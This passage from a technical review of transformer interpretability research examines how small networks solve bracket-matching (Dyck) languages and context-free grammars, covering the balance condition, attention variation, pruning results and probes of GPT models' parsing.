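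In a follow-up, Jiang trained some four-layer models to report the contents of the stack. The type of the last open bracket could be read from these models but not from the ones trained on depth. The training target can therefore change which features of the same strings can be read from a small network. A check on a much larger pretrained model showed no such difference once the models being compared had reached the same accuracy.

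### A run that used the first layer

Sharma and colleagues repeated their main experiments with several other random starting weights and found the same lookup in most of them. They also tested a small version of subject–verb agreement built from sentence templates. Blocking the second-layer link from the verb to its subject lowered accuracy by about 0.5 in three of four networks. The fourth network used both layers for the task.

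One bracket network was about as accurate on distant pairs as the others, but its specialised attention was in the first layer. The researchers leave how it works as an open question.

It cannot have moved the same lookup one layer earlier. In the first layer, the attention score between two positions depends only on the symbols at those positions and on the positions themselves, since no information has yet passed between them. Two strings show why this isn't enough:

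| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First string | ( | [ | ] | { | [ | ] |
| Second string | ( | [ | [ | { | } | ] |

At position 6, the last open bracket is the "{" at position 4 in the first string and the "[" at position 2 in the second. The symbols at positions 2, 4 and 6 are the same in both strings. A first-layer head must therefore give position 2 the same score in both strings, and likewise position 4, so whichever position scores higher is the wrong one for one of the strings. The unusual network must have found the type of the last open bracket by dividing the computation in some other way, although it had the same architecture and training task as the rest.

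## Equally accurate models with different attention patterns

Most of the networks that Sharma and colleagues trained attend almost entirely to the last open bracket, but one with a different pattern was about as accurate. Wen and colleagues argue that we should expect such differences. They prove that a bracket language has many solutions with very different attention patterns, and they trained accurate networks whose patterns differ.

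They use these results to criticise what they call myopic methods, which interpret a network by inspecting one part, such as an attention pattern or a weight matrix, without following how the rest of the network uses that part's output.

### The balance condition

Wen and colleagues analyse two-layer networks that predict the next symbol in Dyck-(k,D). To concentrate on the second layer, they assume a minimal first layer, whose output vector at each position depends only on the bracket there and its depth. The second layer therefore receives the same vector for a "[" at depth 2 wherever it appears and whatever surrounds it.

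Suppose the string so far ends in a closing bracket q. The second layer gives each bracket x in the string a score s(q, x) and a value vector v(x), from which layer normalisation will subtract the average of the components. Before the softmax divides by its total, the contribution of x is

c(q, x) = exp(s(q, x)) v(x).

In the analysed network, layer normalisation comes directly after attention. It discards the length of the summed vector and keeps only its direction, so the softmax's division has no effect.

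The balance condition requires the two brackets of every matched pair to cancel:

c(q, opening bracket) + c(q, its closing bracket) = 0.

This must hold for pairs of every type and depth, and for every q that leaves another bracket open. The value vectors of two partners must therefore point in opposite directions. If the closing bracket's vector is twice as long, the opening bracket must receive twice as much attention, and this ratio must be the same for every q. The condition does not restrict how the head divides its attention between different pairs.

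The strings "( [ ] { [ ]" and "( [ ] ( [ ]" show why the condition is necessary. The first needs "}" next and the second needs ")", and repeating the pair at positions 2 and 3 doesn't change either answer. But if each copy of the pair leaves a remainder r, then m copies add m × r to the sum for both strings, and for large m this shared term is far bigger than the difference between the two sums.

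For example, suppose the other brackets contribute (10, 0) in the first string and (−10, 0) in the second, and each pair leaves (0, 1). With 10 pairs, the sums are (10, 10) and (−10, 10), which are at right angles. With 1,000 pairs, they are (10, 1000) and (−10, 1000), which are about one degree apart. After normalisation these two vectors are almost identical, so the feed-forward network, which is continuous, makes almost identical predictions for them. A network that is correct at every length must therefore have r = 0.

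The proof assumes that the network predicts the correct probabilities at every length, that no value vector vanishes when layer normalisation subtracts the average, and that normalisation can magnify even arbitrarily small vectors. Wen and colleagues also prove a converse. Any attention scores that keep the ratio constant can be part of a perfect network if the first-layer vectors are linearly independent and the feed-forward network is powerful enough. Their feed-forward network has six layers instead of the usual two and a width of order k²D², though they think a smaller one would probably be enough.

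Whether the balance condition guarantees correct predictions depends on the order of operations. A standard GPT network adds the attention output to the residual stream before it normalises, so the softmax's division affects the result. In a long string, the open brackets' share of the average shrinks towards zero, while the vector already in the residual stream keeps its size. A similar balance condition is still necessary in these networks, but it does not guarantee correct predictions at every length. In practice, both designs reached 97 per cent accuracy on short strings and learned similarly varied attention patterns.

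### A solution with uniform attention

A head that attends equally to every symbol satisfies the balance condition if matching brackets have exactly opposite value vectors. Wen and colleagues prove that a two-layer network with such a head can still solve Dyck-(k,D) at any length, using a causal mask and a start marker but no position encoding. Its first layer computes depth by averaging, as in the other constructions that use a start marker.

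In the second layer, each combination of bracket type and depth has its own direction. An opening bracket adds its direction to the sum, and a closing bracket subtracts the direction of its matching opening bracket. In the running example, r, s and c stand for round, square and curly brackets, and the number is the depth of the opening bracket.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
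| Symbol | ( | [ | ] | { | [ | ] |
| Depth | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Value | +r1 | +s2 | −s2 | +c2 | +s3 | −s3 |

The two square pairs cancel, leaving r1 + c2. Attention divides this by 7, the number of symbols including the start marker, and layer normalisation rescales the result to its standard length. The resulting vector encodes every open bracket, with "(" at depth 1 and "{" at depth 2. The residual stream still contains the first-layer vector for the current symbol, which gives the current depth as 2. The feed-forward network looks up the bracket type at depth 2, which is "{", and permits "}".

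This mechanism is closely related to the counting used for Shuffle-k, but it keeps a separate count for each combination of bracket type and depth. The depths preserve the order of the open brackets, so "( [" gives r1 + s2, while "[ (" gives s1 + r2.

The network therefore has a complete record of the stack, but its attention pattern shows no sign of one. The hand-written lookup instead attends to the bracket at the top of the stack and retrieves only that bracket. The full record takes more room because it needs k × D directions, which is 9 for Dyck-(3,3) and 200 for Dyck-(20,10).

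Wen and colleagues checked that training can find a solution of this general kind. They fixed the attention weights to be uniform, trained the rest of the network, and got more than 99 per cent accuracy.

Uneven attention can work just as well. Suppose the head gives five times the normal weight to both brackets of every square pair that opens at depth 2. In the running example, positions 2 and 3 then receive 10/15 of the attention, counting the start marker, and "{" receives only 1/15. The prediction is still "}", because the contributions of the two heavily weighted brackets cancel each other. Treating attention as a measure of importance would therefore be misleading here, since the two brackets that receive the most attention have no effect on the answer.

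A minimal first layer even makes strict stack-like attention impossible for some strings. For example, "( [ ] { [ ]" and "( { } [ [ ]" both end in "]" at depth 2, and both contain one "[" and one "{" at depth 2. Since the second layer receives only type and depth, it must give "[" the same weight relative to "{" in both strings. But the last open bracket is "{" in the first string and "[" in the second, so the head cannot concentrate on the last open bracket in both. The hand-written lookup avoids this by using position to give more weight to the later bracket.

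### Attention patterns after training

The theorem shows that many solutions exist, but training might still favour the stack-like ones. Wen and colleagues tested this on Dyck-(2,4), using balanced strings of fewer than 28 symbols. Their main networks had two layers, one attention head per layer and vectors of 50 numbers. All of them predicted closing brackets with at least 97 per cent accuracy, compared with 50 per cent for guessing between the two types.

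The researchers compared two networks by giving both the same string and adding up the squared differences between their second-layer attention weights. They call this sum the attention variation. The next table gives its average over 40 random initialisations, on a string of four nested pairs of square brackets followed by four nested pairs of round brackets.

| Networks compared | Attention variation |
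|---|---|
| Standard first layer, position as a single number | 2.20 |
| Standard first layer, no position encoding | 2.27 |
| Minimal first layer | 0.24 |
| Randomly generated patterns | 2.85 |

Wen and colleagues conclude from scores close to the random baseline that standard networks learn very different attention patterns. But this baseline is far below the largest possible difference. Two heads that each put all their weight on a single symbol differ by 2 at every position where those symbols differ, so the total over 16 positions could reach about 30. Random patterns score only 2.85 because they spread their weight widely, which makes them similar to each other. A score of 2.20 could come from two networks whose attention is nearly identical at every position except one, where they put all their weight on different symbols.

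Their supplementary measurements are more convincing. On unfinished strings, the variation rose to 14.51 without position encodings and 11.92 with them, partly because some networks attended mainly to the current position and others to the start of the string. Another experiment used a slightly different architecture and averaged the variation over 40 strings of 19 symbols. Its random baseline was 3.33, and the largest possible value was about 36.

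| Language | Layers | First layer | Second layer | Third layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck-(2,4) | 2 | 0.05 | 7.7 | |
| Dyck-(2,4) | 3 | 0.07 | 5.1 | 24.1 |
| Dyck-(3,8) | 2 | 0.18 | 7.0 | |
| Dyck-(3,8) | 3 | 0.15 | 6.3 | 25.5 |

A variation of 24 is possible only if attention is concentrated and points to different places in different networks at most positions. This is good evidence that training does not always lead to the same pattern. But the first layers barely differ. In the three-layer networks, first-layer attention was close to uniform, as computing depth by averaging would require. The networks may therefore share the first step of the hand-written solution and differ only in how they use its result.

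The low score with a minimal first layer also limits the claim. Wen and colleagues suggest that constraining the first layer guides training towards similar solutions. When they changed the learning rate or how the first layer encoded bracket type and depth, the attention patterns changed, and most were not stack-like. However, these networks cannot produce strictly stack-like attention on every string, so their failure to learn it is weak evidence of what an unrestricted network would learn.

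### Approximate balance and longer strings

Real networks train on strings of limited length and never reach the perfect optimum. Wen and colleagues therefore prove an approximate version of the balance condition. Let S be the length of the remainder that a matched pair leaves, and P the strength of the signal from the open brackets, measured on short strings where that signal is weak. For a network that is nearly optimal on strings of length N,

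S ≤ (C / N) × P,

where C does not depend on N. Doubling the length halves the permitted remainder, because a longer string has room for more pairs whose remainders add up.

This version keeps the minimal first layer and assumes that N is greater than 8D and that a small change in the feed-forward network's input changes its output by at most a fixed multiple of that change. Its most demanding assumption is that the training loss is smaller than (q(1 − q)/k²)^N times a small constant, where q is the probability of an opening bracket. For Dyck-(2,4) with q = 1/2, the shortest length allowed is 33, and the loss must be below about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁰. The bound is this strict because the proof needs good predictions even on the rarest strings, which hardly affect the average loss. No ordinary training run reaches a loss near this bound, and the training strings in the experiments were too short for the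 theorem to apply. The theorem suggests a quantity to measure but doesn't guarantee that trained networks are balanced.

Wen and colleagues measured a network's balance violation as the average of S/P. Networks trained in the standard way had high violations. On prefixes of 400 to 500 symbols, about 16 times the length of the training strings, networks with higher violations tended to be less accurate.

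To encourage balance, the researchers added a term to the training loss that penalises any change in the network's predictions for a string when up to D nested bracket pairs are added in front of it. The correct predictions don't change, because the added pairs are already closed. Training with this term reduced the balance violation and improved accuracy on the long strings.

The added term lengthens the training strings by at most eight symbols for D = 4, so extra length alone is unlikely to explain an improvement at 400 symbols. Still, balance may not have caused the improvement, because the term directly trains the network to ignore closed brackets, by whatever mechanism. When the researchers repeated the experiment with unfinished strings, the extra term still lowered the balance violation and improved accuracy, but the correlation between the two disappeared. Balance is therefore a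 useful training goal, but a less reliable predictor of which network will be accurate on long strings.

### What a single weight matrix can reveal

Wen and colleagues also proved a theorem about pruning weight matrices, which here means setting selected individual weights to zero and leaving the others unchanged. If a network with random weights is wide enough and has four times as many layers as a target transformer, then with high probability it can be pruned to closely reproduce the target's output.

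The proof uses half of the random network's layers to imitate the target, with two random layers for each target layer. Pruning makes the other layers pass their input on almost unchanged, and these idle layers can be anywhere in the network. For any one weight matrix, there are therefore two ways to prune the random network that leave this matrix identical but produce networks with different functions. Nobody could tell from the matrix alone which function the network computes.

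The theorem requires bounded inputs and weights, a limit on string length, four-layer feed-forward networks in the random network, and a modified layer normalisation that can let part of its input bypass the rescaling. It also concerns pruned random networks, and does not establish how often training produces such pairs. The two networks differ in their other matrices, so comparing all the weights would tell them apart. The result therefore rules out only the very strong claim that one matrix is enough to identify what a network does.

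A weaker version of the problem does occur in trained networks. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, examined a two-layer network that reports the depth and validity of Dyck-3 strings. Two of its four second-layer heads had output weights about as large as those of the working heads, yet replacing either head's output with its average raised the loss by less than 0.0001. The size of a head's weights did not reliably indicate whether the network used it.

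Wen and colleagues similarly warn about attention patterns that look meaningful. They trained networks to copy bracket strings symbol by symbol. Copying doesn't require analysing a string's structure, and the residual stream already carries each symbol to the output at the same position. The networks reached over 96 per cent accuracy with four layers and over 90 per cent with one. Yet some heads attended only to closing brackets and others avoided one bracket type, which might suggest that the networks were analysing structure. In some of the four-layer networks, other heads attended to their own position, which does help with copying.

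The copying networks are an easy case for causal tests, because removing a head that contributes nothing leaves the output unchanged. In larger models, the result can depend on the kind of test. Wen and colleagues cite research that disabled one head at a time and found that the most important heads were usually hard to interpret. Other research removed heads gradually during training, so the model could adapt, and most of the remaining heads had recognisable functions. Wen and colleagues suggest that the two findings are compatible because the studies define importance differently. A network may need a head as trained, even though it could have learned to work without it.

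### Reading the parts together

The uniform-attention solution is hard to recognise from its attention pattern but easy to explain once the value vectors and the feed-forward network are included. Opening brackets add a mark, closing brackets erase it, and the network reads the mark at the current depth. Because this algorithm is intelligible, the word "myopic" is essential to the paper's title, *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*. Wen and colleagues object to inferring the algorithm from one component, but they accept that researchers can still work out a particular network's circuit and that readable attention patterns can emerge.

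These results weaken the argument that a network probably uses a method because someone has shown that it works, but they do not establish that trained networks with irregular attention use the cancelling method. Balance violations are high after standard training, which suggests that cancellation is at best incomplete. Another process may compensate on short strings.

Causal tests could distinguish cancellation from lookup if they block the right attention link. In the running example, blocking attention from position 6 to the "{" at position 4 breaks both methods, because the lookup loses the bracket it needs and the uniform-attention network loses its only uncancelled mark at depth 2. Blocking attention to the "]" at position 3 should barely affect a lookup, but in the uniform-attention network it leaves the mark for "[" uncancelled, so "[" and "{" both appear to be open at depth 2.

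By this standard, the large drop that Sharma and colleagues measured after blocking the link to the last open bracket does not by itself favour lookup. The better evidence for lookup is that this link received nearly all the attention. A more decisive test would block the links to closed brackets that opened at the current depth, since those are the only closed brackets that would cause errors in a cancelling network.

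### How common is stack-like attention?

Three sets of experiments on trained networks give different impressions of how often stack-like attention appears. They also differ in many other ways.

| | Ebrahimi and colleagues | Wen and colleagues | Sharma and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket types | 1 to 4 | 2 or 3 | 20 to 40 |
| Depth limit | none | 4 or 8 | 10 to 18 |
| Length of training strings | 2 to 50 | under 28 | 22 to 512 in the basic task |
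| Heads per layer | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Position information | causal mask, with or without a start marker | causal mask alone or a single number | learned vectors |
| Measure of attention | whether any head gives its largest weight to the last open bracket | difference between networks | weight on the last open bracket |

None of these studies varied one factor at a time to find which one changes the outcome, so any explanation of the disagreement is a conjecture. With many bracket types, a full record of the stack may take up too much room in the network's vectors. Dyck-(2,4) needs 8 separate directions, which fit easily into a vector of 50 numbers. Dyck-(20,10) needs 200, which do not fit into vectors of 16 to 64 numbers unless the network uses a more compact code. Retrieving one bracket takes much less room, so training may be more likely to produce that method when there are many types.

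String length may have a similar effect. With uniform attention, one open bracket contributes about 1/28 of the average in Wen and colleagues' longest training strings, but only about 1/500 in the longest strings of the basic Dyck-(20,10) task. The networks trained on this task add the attention output to the residual stream before normalising it, so the weak signal is added to a much larger vector. Concentrated attention avoids this problem by giving more weight to fewer brackets.

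Position information seems less likely to be the whole explanation, because Wen and colleagues found similar variation with and without it. Training time is also a weak explanation. Sharma and colleagues trained their basic networks for 500,000 steps, but in the one they tracked closely during training, attention to the last open bracket was already strong after 5,000 steps, when accuracy was near its maximum.

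It is difficult to compare how often networks are stack-like because the studies use different measures and different numbers of networks. Attention variation measures how similar the networks' attention patterns are, not how many are stack-like. Ebrahimi and colleagues' criterion does not require concentrated attention. Wen and colleagues compared 40 random initialisations for each standard architecture, while the evidence for a concentrated lookup comes from roughly a dozen networks, including one exception and some trained on different languages. A fair comparison would require training many networks at several values of k, D and string length, and reporting the share of attention on the last open bracket for each.

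Language models trained on ordinary text have provided little evidence so far. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) reports heads in one such model that recognise nested brackets, and its authors believe this is the first circuit of its kind found outside artificial training settings. They did not compare the heads with the known hand-written algorithms, and they cite Wen and colleagues as a reason to doubt whether trained models learn such algorithms at all.

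### The same behaviour in different coordinates

Networks can also look different because they store the same information along different directions. McCann trained five networks on the Dyck-3 task from independent starting weights, and another five that shared their input and output weights. In both groups, a sparse autoencoder (a model that describes vectors as combinations of a few recurring directions) trained on one network reconstructed another network's vectors less accurately than using the average vector every time. After a single rotation of the other network's vectors, it worked almost as well as on its original network.

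McCann concludes that such networks compute the same function in rotated coordinates. This is plausible for much of the information they store, but it cannot explain the differences in attention that Wen and colleagues found. If two networks differ only by a rotation of the residual stream, with the weight matrices rotated to match, their queries, keys and attention weights are identical.

McCann's own results also suggest that the networks differ by more than a rotation. In the group with shared input and output weights, he used the first network to predict how much removing each of ten components would harm the other networks. The correlation between predicted and measured damage was only 0.52 to 0.69, even after he matched the heads and rotated the coordinates. A rotation would not change the effect of removing a component, so unless the procedure paired the wrong components, the networks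 distribute the computation differently across their components while giving nearly the same answers.

### Several explanations for one network

Wen and colleagues show that different networks can solve the same task in different ways. A separate problem arises when several explanations fit the same network. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem in networks small enough to check exhaustively. Its main example, a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

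The researchers first looked for circuits, meaning parts of the network that still compute XOR when everything else is removed. They found 85 that did so perfectly, and each had an average of about 536 consistent interpretations of its neurons as logic gates. They then started from two candidate algorithms and searched for places where the network might carry them out. They found 159 matches that passed every intervention test, including some for each algorithm.

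In further experiments with networks of various sizes, fewer than 2 per cent had exactly one match of this second kind, and none had only one interpreted circuit. Larger networks had more explanations. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates.

Some of this ambiguity comes from lenient criteria. The circuit test doesn't check what the removed parts were doing, so a circuit that works alone may not be the part that the complete network relies on. Méloux and colleagues discuss stricter standards that would require an explanation to account for the parts it leaves out. They also consider a pragmatic view that accepts several explanations as long as each predicts the network's behaviour and helps people control it. That view suits a researcher who wants to change an output, but it is less helpful for deciding whether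 a bracket network performs a lookup or cancels pairs, since the two accounts predict different results for the same intervention.

In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) studied a related problem in three pretrained language models with one to two billion parameters. The models answered questions that require two facts, such as naming the enemy of the main character in *The Lion King*. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and set them to the values they had when the model answered only the first part. This usually changed the model's preferred answer from the final one ("Scar" in the example) to the intermediate one ("Simba").

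Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons. For some of the questions where the full group changed the model's preferred answer, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it too. This was true for 3 of 10 such questions in the first model, 7 of 10 in the second and 7 of 8 in the third. It happened more often when the model only slightly preferred the correct answer.

The neurons' effects were close to additive, so any subset with a large enough total effect could change the model's preference. Separate subsets can therefore succeed without necessarily being rival mechanisms. Values taken from unrelated questions also weakened the correct answer considerably, so part of the effect was general disruption. The experiment shows that more than one group of neurons can be sufficient to change an answer, but it leaves open whether the model has more than one way of working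 the answer out.

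## GPT models trained on ambiguous context-free grammars

In a bracket string, every phrase ends with a closing symbol. Most context-free grammars have no such marker, and sometimes only later symbols show where a phrase ended. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) trained GPT-2-sized models on grammars designed to make phrase ends hard to find. They conclude that the models largely mimic dynamic programming, the method general parsers use. Their evidence is mostly probes and attention patterns, both of which proved hard to interpret in networks trained on brackets.

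### Phrases without end markers

One of the grammars has these rules for the nonterminal 7:

- 7 → 2 2 1
- 7 → 3 2 2
- 7 → 3 2

The numbers 1, 2 and 3 are the symbols of the finished string, and the numbers from 7 upwards are nonterminals. Another rule, 11 → 9 7 7, puts two 7s side by side. Suppose the string produced by the two 7s begins "3 2 2". The first 7 may have produced all three symbols, or only "3 2", in which case the third symbol belongs to the second 7. If the fourth symbol is another 2, both readings are still possible. If the fifth symbol is then 1, the two 7s must have produced "3 2" and "2 2 1", and if it is 2, the first 7 produced "3 2 2".

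Brackets never cause this problem because an opening bracket directly followed by its closing bracket forms a pair whatever comes later. A machine with one stack can therefore match them immediately. With the rules for 7, such a machine would have to guess where the first phrase ended or track both possibilities.

The ambiguity in the study's main grammars is local. Many parts of a string fit several rules, but the complete string almost always has a single parse tree.

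### The parsing table

Allen-Zhu and Li describe the standard method with a function DP(i, j, a), which is true if the symbol a can produce the stretch of the string from position i + 1 to position j. For a single position, DP is true if a is the symbol there. For a longer stretch, DP(i, j, a) is true if the grammar has a rule a → b₁ b₂ … bₘ and there are cut points

i = i₀ < i₁ < … < iₘ = j

such that DP(iᵣ₋₁, iᵣ, bᵣ) is true for every r from 1 to m. In other words, the stretch splits into consecutive pieces, and each symbol on the right of the rule can produce its piece.

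The next table applies this to "3 2 2 2 1". Each cell shows which symbol can produce the stretch that starts after position i and ends at position j, and a dash means none can. Q is an extra symbol that stands for two 7s in a row and comes from splitting the rule 11 → 9 7 7 into 11 → 9 Q and Q → 7 7.

| | j = 1 | j = 2 | j = 3 | j = 4 | j = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| i = 0 | 3 | 7 | 7 | – | Q |
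| i = 1 | | 2 | – | – | – |
| i = 2 | | | 2 | – | 7 |
| i = 3 | | | | 2 | – |
| i = 4 | | | | | 1 |

The diagonal holds the string itself. The three 7s come from matching "3 2", "3 2 2" and "2 2 1" against the rules. To find Q in the top right corner, the procedure tries each possible cut. Cutting after position 2 works, because DP(0, 2, 7) and DP(2, 5, 7) are both true. Cutting after position 3 fails, because no rule for 7 produces "2 1". So DP(0, 3, 7) is true of the first three symbols, but the final tree doesn't use it.

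The table saves work because the procedure solves each stretch once and reuses the answer in every longer stretch that contains it. Splitting long rules into pairs saves more, since a rule with three symbols on the right needs two cut points for each stretch and a rule with two symbols needs only one. This means the work grows with the third power of the string's length instead of the fourth. For 300 symbols, that reduces the work from about 8 billion steps to 27 million.

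### Which symbol may come next

A model that generates strings also has to know what may follow an unfinished one. Allen-Zhu and Li define a second function, DP₂(j, a), which is true if a may come directly after the first j symbols. If the grammar has a rule b → c a, then

DP₂(i, b) and DP(i, j, c) together imply DP₂(j, a).

If a phrase b may start after position i, and its first part c spans positions i+1 to j, then its second part a may come next. When a phrase may come next, any symbol that can begin it may also come next.

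The prefix "3 2 2 2" can be parsed in two ways if a string may begin with two 7s. Since DP(0, 2, 7) is true, the second 7 may start after position 2, in which case the rule 7 → 2 2 1 accounts for positions 3 and 4 and requires a 1 next. Since DP(0, 3, 7) is also true, the second 7 may instead start after position 3, and the same rule then requires a 2. The next symbol can therefore be 1 or 2, but not 3. If the three rules for 7 are equally likely, 1 and 2 each have a probability of one half. A model that committed to one parse too early would get these probabilities badly wrong.

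Matching the probabilities requires a version of DP₂ that stores numbers in place of true and false, as the inside–outside algorithm does.

### The cfg3 grammars

Allen-Zhu and Li's main family, cfg3, contains seven grammars. Each has seven levels of symbols, with the root at the top and the finished string at the bottom. Every rule rewrites a symbol as two or three symbols of the next level, so a string has between 2⁶ = 64 and 3⁶ = 729 symbols.

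The five hard grammars have only three symbols on each level below the root, which makes parsing harder because the same short sequence fits many different phrases. The number of rules per nonterminal rises from two in cfg3b, the easiest of the five, to three or four in cfg3f, the hardest. The two easy grammars have up to 81 symbols on a level, so a pair of neighbouring symbols is often enough to identify the phrase it belongs to.

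The researchers also trained models on a grammar derived from the Penn Treebank, a collection of parsed English sentences. Its strings average 28 symbols, and a model with 135,000 parameters generated correct ones about 95 per cent of the time. Models that small could not learn cfg3f, whose strings have a median length of 247 symbols.

The standard GPT model in the study has 12 layers, 12 attention heads per layer, vectors of 768 numbers and 86 million parameters. It trained on 4.9 billion symbols of newly generated strings and predicted the next symbol at every position. The researchers compared it with four variants that differ in how attention works. "Relative" and "rotary" attention use the distance between two positions as well as their content. The position-only model learns weights that depend on distance alone. The uniform model learns no attention weights, and its eight heads per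 layer take averages over the last 1, 3, 7 and so on up to 255 symbols.

The table gives the divergence between each model's next-symbol probabilities and the true ones, averaged over positions. Zero would be perfect.

| Model | cfg3b | cfg3h | cfg3g | cfg3f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (absolute positions) | 0.00008 | 0.00078 | 0.00450 | 0.00455 |
| Relative | 0.00011 | 0.00023 | 0.00034 | 0.00043 |
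| Rotary | 0.00009 | 0.00023 | 0.00047 | 0.00060 |
| Position-only | 0.00009 | 0.00027 | 0.00058 | 0.00093 |
| Uniform | 0.00004 | 0.00036 | 0.00069 | 0.00112 |

These numbers are small, but they add up over a long string. For a cfg3f string of median length, the standard model's total is about 1.1, so it typically gives the string between a third and a half of its true probability, depending on whether the logarithm is natural or binary. The relative model typically gives it about nine tenths of its true probability.

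To measure generation accuracy, the researchers had each model write a string from scratch or complete one from its first 50 symbols, then used dynamic programming to check whether the result belonged to the grammar. The models usually succeeded, though the standard one did less well on cfg3g and cfg3f. The researchers also tested a harder version of cfg3i, another of the five grammars, in which each of the three string symbols appeared as one of many interchangeable tokens, 90 in all. When the three sets of tokens did not overlap, the standard model wrote correct strings 98.7 per cent of the time and the relative model 99.3 per cent. When the sets overlapped, so that a token could stand for more than one symbol, the scores were 72.7 and 97.8 per cent.

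The models cannot have done this by memorising strings, because there are too many. If 20,000 samples contain no repeats, there are probably on the order of 20,000², or 400 million, possibilities. On cfg3f, the researchers found this much variety even in the upper levels of the tree, and the lower rules multiply it further.

### Reading phrases from the vectors

The researchers then trained linear probes on the final layer to predict, for every position, the label of the phrase that contains it at each level of the tree. The models' training data did not include these labels. The next table gives the probes' accuracy on cfg3f, from the shortest phrases to the longest.

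| Phrase length | Standard | Relative | Uniform | Untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–3 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 71.3 |
| 4–9 | 97.6 | 97.5 | 98.2 | 49.9 |
| 8–27 | 94.3 | 94.8 | 95.8 | 44.6 |
| 16–81 | 88.4 | 92.9 | 93.2 | 59.1 |
| 32–243 | 85.9 | 93.5 | 93.5 | 68.6 |

The probe scores 68.6 per cent for the longest phrases on the untrained network, but it scores clearly higher on the trained models at every level.

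This probe combines the vectors of the whole string, using learned weights that depend only on position. It needs the whole string because the start of a phrase often doesn't reveal what the phrase will be, but this also lets it combine information that no single vector in the network contains. Allen-Zhu and Li therefore trained a second probe that reads only the vector at the end of a phrase, or that vector and its two neighbours. They report that this probe almost always identifies the phrase correctly in GPT models, but that encoder models trained on masked symbols do not store information about the longest phrases there. The neighbour on the right helps because one more symbol may show whether a phrase has ended, as with "3 2 2".

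Other probes predicted whether a phrase ends at a given position. The standard model scored at least 98.3 per cent on every level of cfg3f, but high scores are easy to reach for the longest phrases. These end only two or three times in a string, so always answering "no" is right about 99 per cent of the time, and the untrained network scored 99.4 per cent against the standard model's 99.7. The comparison is more informative for phrases of 4 to 9 symbols, where the untrained network scored 85.6 per cent and the standard model 98.3.

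The final vector at a position only has to supply the probabilities of three symbols and an end marker. Labels for phrases on five levels are far more than this output requires, so the model plausibly computes them as intermediate results that remain in the residual stream.

However, later positions cannot read the final layer. Attention in layer 12 reads the output of layer 11, so a stored label helps them only if it is present in an earlier layer. The researchers also probed the earlier layers and found that short phrases become readable early and long ones only in deeper layers. This order matches that of a bottom-up parser and is better evidence for the claim than the high scores in the final layer.

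One standard model also learned shorter phrases earlier in training than longer ones. After 2,500 steps, a probe on the model identified the shortest phrases with 99.5 per cent accuracy and the longest with 68.7 per cent, no better than a probe on the untrained network for cfg3f. After 50,000 steps, the scores were 100 and 80.5 per cent.

### Attention between phrase ends

In the trained models, attention depends mainly on the distance between symbols. Some heads attend to nearby symbols and others to distant ones, whatever the symbols are. To see what else influences attention, Allen-Zhu and Li subtracted from each attention weight the average weight for that distance.

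The remaining attention is higher at positions where a phrase ends and drops off quickly one or two positions away. It is strongest when the reading position also ends a phrase and when the two ends are neighbours in the tree, whether they are on the same level or different levels.

The researchers relate these findings to the two ingredients of dynamic programming, storage and a recurrence. Storage corresponds to the phrase labels that the probes find at phrase ends, and the recurrence corresponds to attention between neighbouring ends. In "3 2 2 2 1", the two 7s end at positions 2 and 5. To combine them into Q at position 5, the model must read the label stored at position 2. The second recurrence requires similar reads between phrase ends on different levels, because the model must determine which larger phrase was still unfinished when the latest phrase began.

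This correspondence is appealing because the attention pattern connects exactly the positions where the labels are. But the pattern is an average over many strings, and a preference that appears only after subtracting the effect of distance may account for a small share of the attention. The pattern also doesn't show what the model copies from one phrase end to the other.

### Models that cannot look for phrase ends

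The uniform and position-only models use the same attention weights for every string, so they cannot favour phrase ends. Yet both came closer to the true probabilities than the standard model on the four hardest grammars. On cfg3f, the uniform model's divergence was about a quarter of the standard model's, and its phrase labels were easier to read at every level above the shortest phrases. A model can therefore learn these grammars well without attention between phrase ends, much as it can learn brackets without stack-like attention.

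The comparison is unfair to the standard model because the uniform model has wider vectors, with 1,024 numbers against 768. It is also unfair to content-based attention, because the standard model's weakness seems to lie in its absolute position encoding. The relative model, whose attention also depends on content, did best on the three hardest grammars. The cleanest comparison is between the relative and position-only models, which differ only in whether attention can respond to content. Allowing this cut the divergence from 0.00093 to 0.00043 on cfg3f but made no improvement on cfg3b. Attention to content therefore helps when parsing is hard. The bias towards phrase ends may well be the reason, but the experiment doesn't isolate that bias. The standard model may also depend heavily on reading phrase ends, even though another model learned to manage without doing so.

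### A parser built from fixed attention

Fixed attention might also carry out dynamic programming in a different way. *An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars* (Nandakumar, Qu and colleagues, 2026) constructs such a network by hand. Its grammars have trees in which every path from the root to the string has the same length d, as in cfg3.

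The construction gives each possible tree shape its own attention head in every layer. The shape is the branching pattern without the labels. It determines the position of every phrase, so a head can find the parts of a phrase by position alone. The feed-forward network then looks up which rule has those parts and writes that rule's nonterminal into a component of the vector reserved for that level. Each of the d transformer layers moves one level up the tree. A further 5d + 7 feed-forward layers work down from the root, finding which nonterminals may come next at each level, until they reach the permitted symbols. For the depth of cfg3, where d = 6, this makes 6 transformer layers followed by 37 feed-forward layers.

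The number of layers grows only with the depth of the tree, even though the length of the strings can grow exponentially with that depth. The result also confirms that a transformer can keep phrase labels in separate directions, where a linear probe would find them.

The theorem has serious gaps as an explanation of the trained models. It requires all rules for the same nonterminal to have the same length, and the rules for 7 already break this condition. Splitting 7 into one symbol for each length would fix that, but the construction would still need an impossibly large number of heads. If every nonterminal can have either two or three parts, the number of shapes grows from s at one level to s² + s³ at the next. Starting from a single symbol, this gives 2, 12, 1,872 and, after six levels, about 10⁸⁸. The uniform model has eight heads per layer, so it must use a method that needs far fewer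 heads, whether or not that method is a form of dynamic programming.

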